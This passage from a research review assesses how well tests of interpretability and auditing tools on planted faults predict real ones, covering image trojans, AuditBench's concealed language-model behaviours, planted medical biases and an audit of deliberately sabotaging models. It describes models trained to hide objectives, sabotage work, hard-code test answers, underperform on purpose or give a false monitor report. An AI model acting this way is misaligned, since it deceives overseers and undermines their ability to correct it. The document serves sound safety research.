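Casper, Yun and colleagues call using trojans "a basic sanity check" and acknowledge that not all real bugs are likely to resemble trojans. The 2023 paper adds that planting a trojan tends to create a strong association between trigger and answer, so finding the trojan may be much easier than debugging a real model.

If trojans are easier to find than real faults, failing the check should count for more than passing it. A method that can't help people recognise a sticker that controls the model's answer 95% of the time is unlikely to help them find a fainter association of the same kind. A method that passes can reveal a strong link between one recognisable feature and one class, but it may still miss a link that is weak, diffuse (such as a hospital's colour cast), or hard for a layperson to recognise.

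Failure is not conclusive, though. Casper and colleagues used only 12 trojans and multiple-choice questions, and they say this makes it unclear how strongly a failure counts against a tool. The fork example shows how much can depend on one trojan and one set of pictures. A method may also fail because it was built for another kind of fault. TABOR, for example, had recovered triggers of a few pixels in earlier work.

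Trojans are also harder to find than natural artifacts in one respect, because an ordinary dataset contains few or no examples of the trigger. A natural artifact is by definition in the training data, where a person or a method such as SpRAy can look for it. Feature synthesis may therefore be more useful for faults that don't appear in the available images, and simpler methods that score poorly on trojans could still find artifacts that do appear there.

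### What the same tools found in an ordinary network

Casper and colleagues also ran SNAFUE on a ResNet18 with no planted trojans. For each pair of classes, SNAFUE generated ten patches, picked the 300 most similar pictures from a set of 265,457 natural ones, and pasted those into 50 pictures of the first class. It kept the ten that most raised the network's confidence in the second class. It left out any picture the network already associated with that class.

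SNAFUE found that pasting a picture of a cat onto an envelope could make the network answer "carton", and that pasting a young child onto a tandem bicycle could make it answer "tricycle". Casper and colleagues attribute these errors to biases in the dataset, which would make them model artifacts. They attribute other errors, such as confusing black and white birds with killer whales, to the way the network represents pictures. SNAFUE also found working patches for all nine pairs of classes for which earlier researchers had reported such attacks. Robust feature-level adversaries, the best single method on the trojans, had produced the earlier attacks for three of those pairs, but a person had to interpret the generated patches and try out natural pictures by hand.

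These findings are evidence of dependence because each comes from an edit that changed the network's answer. Their frequency is harder to judge. Across 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes, 6.9% of the selected pictures changed at least half of the network's answers to the intended class. Patches cut from actual pictures of that class, screened in the same proportion, did so 10.4% of the time. The selected pictures therefore succeeded about two-thirds as often, which is a lot for pictures that the network did not associate with the class. Randomly chosen pictures, screened the same way, would be a better comparison because they would show how much the search contributes.

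Results were much weaker in the one experiment with a safety motive. Casper and colleagues wanted to know how a vision system in a car might overlook a pedestrian, so they looked for objects that would make the network mistake clothing for vehicles, street signs or traffic lights. Only one of 1,000 selected pictures caused such a mistake in at least half of the clothing pictures. The network might be fairly robust to combinations of clothing and other objects, or SNAFUE might be poor at finding the ones that fool it. The network was a general image classifier and was not part of any vehicle.

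Of the nine methods, SNAFUE has the most extensive evidence on natural faults, but it scored 39% on the planted trojans and found only one of the four secrets. It may do better on natural faults because it searches natural pictures. Casper and colleagues did not run the other eight methods on the same pairs of classes, so we can't tell whether the ranking on trojans predicts the ranking on natural faults.

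### Newer tests of trojan defences

The scores above date from 2023 and 2024 and come from older convolutional networks. Newer tests often measure something other than whether a person can name the trigger. *DISTIL* (2025) reconstructs triggers using a diffusion model, a type of image generator, guided by the classifier under examination. It then uses the reconstructed triggers to separate trojaned models from clean ones, and reports accuracy up to 7.1% higher than alternative methods on a standard collection of trojaned classifiers and 9.4% higher on object detectors. This helps someone screening downloaded models, but a method can identify a trojaned model correctly without anyone recognising the trigger. With natural artifacts, there is also no class of clean models to compare against.

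The trojan contest at SaTML in March 2026 used language models instead of image classifiers. According to UNIST, which entered again, contestants had to weaken hidden triggers in 18 models across six tasks. Its team combined several techniques, including storing parameters at lower precision and merging models. Such changes can disable a trigger without revealing what it was, so a high score would not show that a method can find faults.

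## Planted hidden behaviours in language models

A language model's fault may be a tendency that shows only in certain conversations, such as flattering its users, favouring one country's interests when it discusses policy, or recommending stronger treatment for younger patients. Often there is no patch or tag for a heatmap to mark, so an examiner mostly has to talk to the model, sometimes with access to its activations. The examiner succeeds by describing the behaviour accurately enough to satisfy a judge who knows the answer.

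Researchers test examiners on model organisms, which are models they have trained to have a known unwanted behaviour. Some of these behaviours depend on an irrelevant feature of the input, such as a patient's race, so they count as model artifacts. Others, such as constant flattery, are not artifacts, but the test works the same way.

### From human teams to an automated investigator

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model the objective of earning high scores from its reward model, the program that rates its answers during training (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). They also trained the model to conceal this objective, then had four teams look for it without telling them what it was. Three teams found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*.

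A test with four teams and one model is too small to show which tools matter, and the teams can't repeat it once they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore gave the same challenge to an agent, a language model that chooses and uses tools by itself. The agent also uncovered the hidden goal. In one example, interpretability tools led it to suspect that a model recommends bottled water too often, and it confirmed this by testing the model.

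An agent can repeat an audit thousands of times, so researchers can compare tools on many planted behaviours. AuditBench compares tools this way across 56 models and 14 behaviours.

### Four ways to plant each behaviour

Every AuditBench model starts from Llama 3.3 70B and plays an invented assistant called PRISM-4. Some behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in many replies. Others appear only in particular contexts. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and treats everyone else normally, and another makes up citations when users ask for sources on AI safety.

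Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. In the first, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In the second, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. Models trained on these descriptions, without demonstrations, still showed the behaviour when told that they were PRISM-4.

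In a summary from March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained on documents revealed their hidden behaviour in response to about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on conversations in response to about 9%. Because an examiner could find such behaviour just by asking, the researchers trained the models not to reveal it. They collected the revealing answers, had a language model rewrite them, and used two training methods. The first trained the models to imitate the rewritten answers. The second, KTO, also used the original answers as examples of what to avoid, and reduced both rates to about 2% or less.

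The researchers trained four models for each behaviour, one for each combination of two planting methods and two concealment methods. To check that each model had learned its behaviour, they ran 50 scenarios on it and had a language model score the replies. All 56 models showed their planted behaviour more strongly than Llama did without this training.

### What helped the investigator

The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model and set its instructions, and in 12 of the 13 conditions it has one extra tool. Black-box tools work only with the model's inputs and outputs:

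- Prefilling forces the reply to begin with words that the agent chooses.
- User sampling makes the model write the user's message instead of the assistant's.
- Text completion makes it continue a text outside any conversation.
- Petri is a separate program that holds test conversations based on a list of scenarios. The agent can read the results.

The first three also have scaffolded versions, in which a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs and the tool returns all the outputs together.

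White-box tools use the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder breaks them into features with short text labels. The logit lens converts activations from the middle of the model into the words they would produce at the output. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations. The other two tools steer the model by adding a vector to its activations as it writes. One vector should make it more honest, and the other should have an effect similar to prefilling.

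After writing 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the agent submits ten guesses, and the run succeeds if any of them matches the planted behaviour. The researchers ran each condition 16 times on each model, for a total of 896 runs.

| Extra tool | Successful runs, all 56 models (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0 |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6 |
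| The same three without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0 |
| Petri | 30.9 |
| Honesty steering | 22.3 |

The white-box tools did worse than the scaffolded black-box tools. One example of the latter is user sampling, in which the model writes users' messages. The model that favours Anthropic researchers wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. With the scaffolded tool, the agent found this favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, while none of the white-box tools helped.

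These success rates are discovery rates. The benchmark has no false discovery rate, because the agent is not penalised for nine wrong guesses and all 56 models have a planted behaviour. The agent also knows there is one to find. As in other semi-controlled tests, a wrong guess is not necessarily a false alarm, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove Llama's own quirks.

### How much depends on the training method

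The 58.0% success rate for scaffolded text completion is an average of very different results. On models trained on documents, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of runs when the model had learned to conceal the behaviour by imitation and in 82.6% when it had learned to do so by KTO. Each group contains the same number of models, so the rate on models trained on conversations must have been about 31%.

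Text completion uses the same format as the model's training documents, so the model may simply reproduce their contents. A fault that arose in ordinary training may have no documents describing it, so the higher figures may be weak evidence of how well the tool would find such a fault.

The effect of white-box tools also depended on how the models were trained. On models trained on documents and taught concealment by imitation, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Among models taught concealment by KTO, the tools lowered it by 3.5 points for those trained on documents and by 3.8 points for those trained on conversations. Models trained on conversations and taught concealment by KTO were the hardest group. Their average success rate over all conditions was 22.2%, compared with 51.3% for the easiest group, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points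 for this group.

The 14 behaviours are the same in every group, so this gap comes from the training. It might still reflect how strongly each model shows its behaviour, which AuditBench does not hold constant. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this with small models that mention submarines in military contexts, prefer Italian food or state false facts about baking. They adjusted seven training methods until the models with a given behaviour showed it about equally often. Four white-box methods still differed widely in how well they revealed the behaviour. It was often hardest to detect when the experimenters had worked it into the original training data instead of adding it afterwards.

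### Evidence that the agent did not use

A tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. To measure a tool on its own, they ran it on a fixed set of inputs and gave the output to a language model. In one version, the language model had to guess the behaviour. In the other, it was told the behaviour and had to judge whether the output was strong evidence for it. The second version is easier to pass because many clues are obvious only to someone who already knows the behaviour.

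One reason for the gap is that the agent often didn't use its tool. In two-thirds of the runs where it had unscaffolded text completion, the agent never used it. Scaffolded text completion reliably reveals hidden behaviours in document-trained models, but the agent found those behaviours in only about 15% of runs.

A tool can also mislead the agent. Under honesty steering, models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent investigated those. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern opportunities for serious sabotage, which few of the planted behaviours involve. With Petri's results, the agent identified a model's habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone. But it identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, down from 60, as it spent less time exploring for itself.

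Even relevant evidence may not lead the agent to the right guess. One model hard-codes the expected test answers, so its code only appears to solve the problem. Its sparse autoencoder features were related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions.

Sparse autoencoders helped most clearly with a model that is sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in 8 of 16 runs with the autoencoders' features and in 1 of 16 without them. However, an activation oracle and two of the scaffolded tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes each. The model was also one of 12 on which the researchers had developed their tools.

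### A fault that nobody had planted

The AuditBench models also had an unintended fault. Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model read 11,060 of the agent's transcripts and look for unwanted behaviour that had not been planted. It found that some models continued past the end of their reply and invented the user's next message. A more specific search found this in 2,240 transcripts, all but five of them from models trained with KTO.

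The cause was an error in the KTO data. In about 11% of the training examples, the target text was a user's message instead of the assistant's. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all their experiments. In the worst model, the rate fell from 66.3% of replies to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms.

This example includes both finding and confirming a natural fault, and neither step required access to activations. But the fault was unusually easy to find because it was frequent, anyone could recognise it in a transcript, and the models trained without KTO provided a clean comparison. The reader also flagged other unplanned behaviours, but the researchers could not reliably reproduce them in about 17,000 further samples.

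### Planting bias in a medical model

In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted biases that a medical model might learn from its data. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions in which a patient's race, gender or age determined the answer, and on questions about other patients in which it did not. They accepted a model if it gave the biased answer often enough when the feature was present and rarely enough when it was absent.

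| Feature | Biased answer | Rate before training (%) | Required with / allowed without the feature (%) | Models that qualified | Reasoning that uses the feature (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian patient | Low-intensity medication or dose | 26 | 60 / 30 | 61 of 162 | 79 |
| Woman | Rheumatoid arthritis | 4 | 75 / 5 | 59 of 162 | 44 |
| Patient aged 19, 23 or 28 | Aggressive treatment | 30 | 60 / 30 | 43 of 279 | 9 |

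Most of the models failed this uptake check, which shows that planting a fault often doesn't work. Wang and colleagues argue that even a model that passes may be unsuitable, because training can damage it in ways that affect the audit. They examined an earlier set of models that other researchers had trained to answer only yes or no. When asked to explain a decision, one of these models gave no reason, which leaves an auditor without an obvious clue. Their framework therefore also compares each model with the original in two other ways.

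One is general ability, which they measure with tests of knowledge and conversation and, for the medical models, with ordinary medical questions. The other is naturalness. For the naturalness of a model's reasoning, a judge sees worked solutions to maths problems and has to tell whether the trained or the original model wrote them. If the judge is right with frequency d, the score is

min(2(1 − d), 1)

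A judge who can only guess has d = 0.5, which gives a perfect score of 1, while d = 0.75 gives a score of 0.5. To score how natural the activations are, the researchers average the difference between the two models' activations on unrelated text and convert the result into words. The score is the share of those words that do not reveal what the training was about.

To balance these criteria against the strength of the bias, they mix the parameters of the original model, W₀, with those of the biased one, W₁:

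W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

In one age-biased model, lowering q from 1 gradually raised accuracy on medical questions from 82% to 97% of the original model's level. The bias stayed about as strong down to q = 0.8, but was too weak to qualify at 0.6 and below.

### When a model mentions its bias

The auditor in this study was the language model Gemma 4 31B. It was told that the subject was a medical model that might be biased. It first received ten of the subject's answers, three of them to questions containing the feature, and then had up to 15 turns to ask its own questions. A judge scored its description of the bias from 1 to 5. All 163 models in the audit were biased, so the results include no false-alarm rate.

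The auditor did best on race and worst on age, the same order as in the last column of the table. Wang and colleagues had trained the models only on choosing the biased answer, not on giving reasons. When asked to reason step by step, the models with the race bias often mentioned the patient's ethnicity, but those with the age bias hardly ever mentioned age. Across the models, how often a model mentioned its bias correlated at 0.79 with how well a black-box audit recovered it.

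A detection score therefore partly measures whether the test model states its fault. But the correlation rests on only three biases. If every race-biased model scored above every gender-biased one on both measures, and every gender-biased one above every age-biased one, the correlation would be about 0.88 even with no relationship among models that share a bias. The observed 0.79 is therefore good evidence that the three biases differ, but it can't show that, among models with the same bias, those that mention it more often are easier to audit.

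The validation criteria predicted audit success less well than the paper's summary suggests. The researchers correlated five criteria with the auditor's score for each combination of the three biases and four sets of tools. Only one of these 60 correlations remained significant after they corrected for multiple testing, and it was negative, meaning that gender-biased models with better conversational ability were harder to audit. The criteria are useful for rejecting a damaged test model, but not for adjusting an audit score to account for how the model was made.

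White-box tools again gave mixed results. The researchers tried honesty steering, sparse autoencoders and the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for changes between layers, and all three helped the auditor with the race bias. In one case, the Jacobian lens showed the words "ethnicity", "dosage" and "minimal" for a question about an Asian patient, and the auditor went from vaguely describing unsafe answers to naming underdosing.

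Steering lowered the average score on the age bias by 0.21 points. One steered model mentioned lithium, a drug that was not in the question, and in one run the auditor pursued only the theory that the model was biased towards lithium and never tested age. The age result is the most worrying for a hospital, because the bias affects treatment and reading the model's reasoning would seldom reveal it. However, the auditor with black-box access used an average of only 3.4 of its 15 turns, so a more persistent one might have found more without any extra tool.

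### Testing an audit of released models

One of Anthropic's risk reports cites the pre-release audits of Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 as evidence that current models are unlikely to sabotage the company's work. Nobody knows for certain what those audits should have found, so *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tests a lightweight version of the audit on models for which the correct answer is known.

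Three versions of Sonnet 4.5 were trained to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, but were not trained to hide it. Two other versions had no such training. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model, using the same settings as in a real audit. Bowman, who has a similar role in the real audits, then had two hours to decide which models had been trained to sabotage. He classified all five correctly, putting the probability of sabotage training above 97% for the three that had it and below 50% for the other two.

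The agent's report and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but it lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of them. The averages were also poor evidence because the two benign models misbehaved more than the released Sonnet 4.5 does. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores, which a developer with a similar report could do too.

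This test supports the procedure, but it doesn't independently confirm what the audits found in released models, because Anthropic supplied the models, the agent and the auditor. Behaviours that nobody planted can also be hard to confirm. In one conversation, a benign model acting as a monitor gave a clearly false and misleading report, but Bowman could not find a second clear example. The report could reflect a rare disposition or be a single bad answer. An outside team could check such a behaviour by repeating the conversation many times and varying its details.

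Even a confirmed finding does not show how often the behaviour will occur in use. Anthropic says such evaluations test for the most concerning actions a model might take in simulated situations, not for how likely those situations are. Treutlein and colleagues warn that the scores are meaningful only for comparing models, because they depend on an arbitrary and deliberately difficult mix of prompts.

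### When an audit finds nothing

How far a clean result should reassure a developer depends on the audit's discovery rate. Let p be the probability of a fault before the audit and d the probability that the audit finds such a fault. If the audit never flags a sound model, the probability of a fault after a clean result is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose a model has a 10% probability of containing a hidden behaviour before an audit. If the audit finds nothing, that probability falls to about 4.5% at the 58% discovery rate of the best AuditBench tool, but only to about 8% at the 22.2% average for the hardest group of models. A real audit would probably be more thorough than one AuditBench run, but nobody knows which of these planted behaviours a naturally occurring one would resemble.

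Repeating an audit helps only if the audit misses faults by chance. AuditBench suggests that many misses are systematic. Audits using only chat found the animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs, but on one model they found scepticism about regulation in 1 of 16. More runs of the same kind may therefore add little, though a different tool can help a great deal.

The Anthropic test caught all three saboteurs, but this is a small sample, and a procedure that catches only 37% of such models would still catch all three about 5% of the time. The result also applies only to models that sabotage openly. Treutlein and colleagues name three harder cases that they did not test: models that do slightly worse work on purpose, models trained to hide their intentions, and models that recognise a test and behave well during it. In an earlier auditing game cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, black-box access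 was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed, so a clean black-box audit is weak evidence that a model is not underperforming on purpose.

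## How far results on planted artifacts carry over to real ones

Only some of the seven cases allow a direct comparison between the controlled test and a more realistic one, because the researchers often measured different things in each.

| Case | Controlled result | Real or more realistic result | Same quantity? | What carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations (Adebayo and colleagues) | Gradient maps matched the ideal map at 0.65 for models relying on a tag and 0.56 for clean ones | Users who saw SmoothGrad maps rated a reliant model 3 out of 5 and a clean one 4 | No | Trend: maps separated the two kinds of model only weakly |
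| SpRAy (Delzer and Bender) | 19 of 20 minority pictures found among generated squares | 13 of 20 among smiling faces, no usable labels for blond ones | Yes | Not the score; only one method, so no ranking |
| DORA (Bykov and colleagues) | AUC of 0.87 for digits among photograph classes | 6 of 29 flagged neurons identified as text detectors | No | Unknown |
| Blindspots (Plumb and colleagues) | PlaneSpot found 88% on drawn shapes | 48% on COCO photographs | Yes, with looser thresholds | Trends and PlaneSpot's first place, but not the score or the rest of the ranking |
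| Medical artifacts (Pahde and colleagues) | Average precision of 0.92–1.00 for planted artifacts | 0.83–1.00 for natural ones | Yes | Roughly the score |
| Trojans (Casper and colleagues) | 49% of answers right with all nine methods | 6.9% of SNAFUE's pictures changed at least half of an ordinary network's answers | No | Unknown |
| Language models (Sheshadri and colleagues) | 51.3% average success on the easiest group of models | 22.2% on the hardest group | Yes, but both groups have planted behaviours | Neither the score nor most gains from tools |

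The score held up only for the medical artifacts, where the task was easier because it used labelled examples to retrieve images. SpRAy and the blindspot methods had to find the groups without labelled examples, and their scores fell sharply.

Replacing generated images with photographs also accounts for much of those falls. The COCO blindspots and the watermarks on the smiling faces were planted too, so the falls don't simply measure the difference between planted and natural faults. Pahde and colleagues come closest to isolating that difference, because they scored planted and natural artifacts in the same datasets by the same measure. They found little difference, except for the pacemakers. A similar comparison for discovery would have testers search skin images that contain natural rulers and a planted object of similar size and frequency, without telling them about either. The model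 would also need to depend equally on both.

Scores on planted artifacts might be too high for at least five reasons. Experiments show that the choice of settings, the number of faults in a model and the method of planting can each change a score, but not how much each contributes to the gap between planted and real artifacts. The evidence on the artifacts' strength and simplicity is mixed. The effect of what testers know is mostly conjecture, except for the effect of having access to a clean copy of the model.

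### Stronger or simpler artifacts

People who saw all the methods' output identified 81% of Casper and colleagues' natural-feature triggers, which were the weakest of the trojans, compared with 8% of the much stronger style triggers. This doesn't fit the idea that planted artifacts are easy to find because models depend on them heavily. When a person has to interpret the result, how easily a trigger can be recognised and named seems to matter more than its strength, and a fork is easier to recognise and name than a texture.

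For language models, Szablewski and colleagues removed most differences in the strength of behaviour within each group of models, and the detection scores still varied widely. Groups that showed their behaviour more often were easier to interpret, but each group had a different behaviour, so strength may not be the reason. Training models to show the same behaviour at several rates would separate the effect of strength from the effect of the behaviour itself.

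There is better evidence that the type of feature matters. In their tests on drawn shapes, Plumb and colleagues chose the features that defined each blindspot independently of the other factors. All four methods were worse at finding blindspots that depended on whether the square was above the middle of the image. The type of feature generally mattered less for PlaneSpot and Spotlight, which use the tested model's representation, than for Domino and Barlow, which use another model's.

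Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy's labels got worse as the misleading feature became more complex, from background brightness to gender. Their datasets also differ in other ways, such as how clear-cut the feature is, so this isn't a matched comparison. Many ovarian follicles are close to the boundary between "small" and "large", so some of SpRAy's errors may be on cases that people would also dispute. Earlier tests of the ClArC correction methods mostly used artifacts that appeared in only one class and were either present or absent, whereas a natural artifact such as size has no sharp boundary.

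### What the tester knows

A general warning about spurious signals made some of Adebayo and colleagues' participants more suspicious but no better at telling the models apart. More specific hints, like those the contestants had about the four secret trojans, probably help more, but nobody ran the same contest without hints, so their effect is a guess. Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who didn't know the artifact could have drawn their cluster boundaries, but this is also a guess.

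Szablewski and colleagues tested how much access to a clean copy matters by using activation oracles and the logit lens with and without a comparison to the original model. The comparison improved the results wherever they rose above the noise. It also changed which models looked easy. For the models that prefer Italian food, the oracle's scores differed greatly between training methods when it could compare activations, but were roughly constant when it couldn't. Developers seldom have a clean copy when they look for natural faults, so scores obtained with one may be a poor guide to how well a method will find them.

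### Settings chosen with the answer key

Plumb and colleagues chose each method's settings using known blindspots in the drawn shapes, and they acknowledge that their settings for the photographs were probably not the best.

Poor settings alone probably don't explain the fall, though. Even with the worst settings tried on the shapes, three of the methods found a larger share of the blindspots than they did on the COCO photographs, where the thresholds were looser. PlaneSpot found 57% on the shapes and 48% on COCO, Spotlight found 48% and 14%, and Domino found 48% and 38%. Settings could still explain the whole fall if photographs need very different values from shapes. They could more easily explain Barlow's result, since its 9% on COCO is within its range of 7–48% on the shapes.

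When Delzer and Bender plotted SpRAy's coordinates, UMAP separated the groups more sharply than t-SNE but tended to split the majority into several clusters. People who know there are two groups can ignore the extra divisions, but otherwise they may take each cluster for a separate strategy of the model.

The language-model benchmark has a milder version of the problem. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, checking whether the tools' output was informative about the true behaviour. All 12 had learned by imitation to conceal that behaviour, which made models easier to audit, and the overall success rates include them. Separate rates for the other 44 would show how much this matters.

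### Several faults in one model

Plumb and colleagues found that discovery rates fell on both shapes and photographs when a model had more blindspots. On the shapes, the false discovery rate also rose. This is good evidence that tests with a single fault are too optimistic, and many earlier benchmarks used only one.

Unplanned artifacts can have the same effect. In Delzer and Bender's tissue images, a black bar interfered with SpRAy's detection of the tint. A real model could have far more than three faults, but no experiment in the seven cases measures the decline beyond that number, so extending the trend to such a model is conjecture.

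### Traces left by planting

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues tested whether planting a behaviour makes it artificially easy to find. They examined 33 model organisms built from seven language models. Some had learned false facts from invented documents, and others had learned to give risky financial advice or to hide a secret word.

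They ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through each model organism and through the model it came from. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference in activations:

δ̄ = average of (h_planted − h_original)

If the training had affected only the relevant topics, this average, δ̄, should contain little information about them. To read it, they inserted δ̄ into a model's activations and recorded the words the model predicted. At the most informative position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words related to the planted topic, depending on the type of organism and the model. They also added a multiple of δ̄ to the activations while the model was writing. In one such test, they asked a model with false beliefs about baking for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and it wrote about cakes.

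An agent that received this information and could send five prompts to both models identified the general topic of the training for 91% of the organisms. An agent that could only chat did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The first agent got the details right less often. Averaged over repeated runs, only 30% of its descriptions scored at least 4 out of 5.

Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. To test this, they replaced the part of the organism's activations that lies along δ̄ with the corresponding part from the original model:

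h_new = P h_original + (I − P) h_planted, where P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖²

The change made all three models tested worse at predicting the planted documents. Two became better at predicting ordinary web text, as expected if the trace came from overfitting. The third became slightly worse at this, but replacing its activations along unrelated directions had about the same effect.

The broad training that turns a language model into a chat assistant left little or no detectable trace. This is the most direct evidence that tests on model organisms can overstate what a tool would find in an ordinary model. But chat training is not a fault, so although the experiment shows that narrow training leaves an unusually clear trace, we can only infer that a naturally learned fault would not.

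Mixing unrelated text into the training data may weaken the trace that planting leaves. Adding one ordinary text for every ten planted documents greatly reduced the trace, and with equal numbers none of the agents averaged above 2 out of 5. But some models, especially a small version of Llama, also learned the false facts less well. When Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of the behaviour constant, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data lowered the activation oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Part of the earlier effect may therefore have come from weaker planting, though the two studies also used different tools.

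Having one model learn from another's answers had a larger effect. Szablewski and colleagues used their model organisms as teachers and trained clean models of a different type on the teachers' answers. The students showed the behaviour about as often, but the oracle identified it in only 16.3% of its attempts, compared with 41.1% for organisms trained directly. When the teachers had learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the oracle succeeded in only 5.6% of attempts. The oracle may have done worse because the students saw only the teachers' ordinary-sounding answers, not the unnatural texts the teachers were trained on. All of these models have only about a billion parameters, so the effect may differ in larger ones.

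Some planted behaviours leave no readable trace. The medical models that Wang and colleagues trained without unrelated data scored at least 0.989 out of 1 for natural activations. Adding chat data introduced a different trace: bulleted lists appeared in 11.1% of those models' worked solutions, compared with 1.5% of the original model's.

Planting can also make a behaviour harder to find by damaging the model. When Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of the models from Szablewski and colleagues, the logit lens tended to reveal more about models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A test on a damaged model could therefore underestimate the logit lens.

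For images, Anders and colleagues' patch experiment is the clearest evidence that detection depends on how an artifact is planted. Their trojan detector found the patch only when they had also relabelled the patched photographs. Natural artifacts usually appear with a correct label, as the patch did in photographs of real airplanes, where the detector missed it.

### Two calculations as illustrations

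Even if a method works equally well on planted and natural artifacts, its reports may be much less reliable on a real model because artifacts are rarer there. Suppose that n units of a model include a that have learned artifacts, and that a method flags a share d of these and a share f of the others. On average, the share of its reports that are correct is about

da / (da + f(n − a))

Suppose a method detects 90% of artifacts and has a false-positive rate of 5%. With 10 artifacts among 210 units, as in DORA's digit test, it would produce on average 9 correct reports and 10 false alarms, so about 47% of its reports would be correct. With 5 artifacts among 2,048 units, the size of the CLIP layer that Bykov and colleagues examined, it would produce on average 4.5 correct reports and about 102 false alarms, so only about 4% would be correct. Checking 107 units to find four or five artifacts may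 still be worthwhile in a hospital, but it is more than five times as many as the 19 in the digit test.

Getting back to 47% would require a false-positive rate of about 0.24%. The digit test is too small to measure a rate that low. With 200 ordinary units, it would produce about half a false alarm on average. Even a result of no false alarms would be consistent with a considerably higher rate.

In the other illustration, a method finds all 12 of 12 planted artifacts. If it misses a share m of such artifacts, the probability of this result is (1 − m)¹², which is 5% when m is about 22%. At 95% confidence, the miss rate could therefore still be as high as about 22%. To bring this upper limit below 5%, the method would have to find 59 out of 59.

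This limit holds only if the planted artifacts are independent random draws from the kind of artifact the method will face later. A perfect result on 12 stickers sets no limit on the miss rate for a hospital's colour cast. Repeated tests of the same fault also provide less evidence than tests of new faults. The language-model benchmark has 56 models but only 14 behaviours. If an agent found every behaviour, a cautious calculation would use 14 as the sample size, giving an upper limit of 19% on the miss rate.

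### What toy tests are good for

In a toy setup, experimenters can change one property of a fault and leave everything else alone, which is much harder with photographs. With drawn shapes, Plumb and colleagues could separate the effects of the number and breadth of blindspots by comparing their results, but with photographs they had to train further sets of models.

Toy tests also expose failures with little effort. The methods had the same difficulties with numerous and narrow blindspots on photographs as on the drawn shapes, so the toy test had identified real weaknesses.

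Toy tests are less reliable for choosing between methods. Spotlight did better than Domino on the drawn shapes but much worse on COCO. The ranking of correction methods can also change. With true labels, Deep Feature Reweighting was the least effective of Delzer and Bender's five methods on the symmetric squares and the second most effective on the follicles, where it had far more pictures to learn from.

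Plumb and colleagues caution against treating a discovery rate on generated images as an estimate of the rate on realistic ones. PlaneSpot's 88% is useful for comparing versions of the method under the same conditions, but it is a poor forecast of what a developer would find in a medical model.

### A test sequence for a real system

The following sequence deals with most of these problems. Developers run toy tests before it, while they are still designing a method or deciding whether the method deserves a more expensive test.

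1. Run an uptake check on each test model, both with and without the planted artifact. Publish the number of models that failed, since excluding them can favour some methods.

2. Train clean control models in the same way, from several random starting points. For language models, some controls should have the same amount of narrow training on a harmless topic, so that a method can't succeed just by noticing that someone fine-tuned the model. Szablewski and colleagues used another inexpensive control: they applied the scoring for one behaviour to models with a different behaviour, and treated any resulting score as noise.

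3. Give the models to testers who don't know what the artifact is or which models have one. A tester should write down a hypothesis before anyone who knows the answer scores it. Szablewski and colleagues did this for activation oracles and steering. For the logit lens, a judge who knew the behaviour looked for relevant words directly, which is an easier test to pass.

4. Fix all settings beforehand, including how many reports the testers will check. Developers can tune a method on different planted artifacts from those in the final test, or use a criterion that doesn't require the answer. Minder and colleagues, for example, chose the strongest steering at which the model's text stayed coherent.

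5. Plant artifacts in copies of the real system, using its own data and training procedure as far as possible. They should vary in type and strength, and some copies should have several. Using more than one method of planting shows whether the results depend on traces of the planting itself.

6. Run the same procedure on the original system, without any planted artifacts. A planted one can overwhelm other signals: Minder and colleagues could still identify the planted topic when the activation differences also included all the changes from chat training.

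7. Confirm each new report by intervention and on outside data. Edit the suspected artifact and count how many decisions change, with a control edit of similar size elsewhere in the input. Then test whether the same dependence appears on data from another source, and have an expert judge whether the feature is irrelevant to the task.

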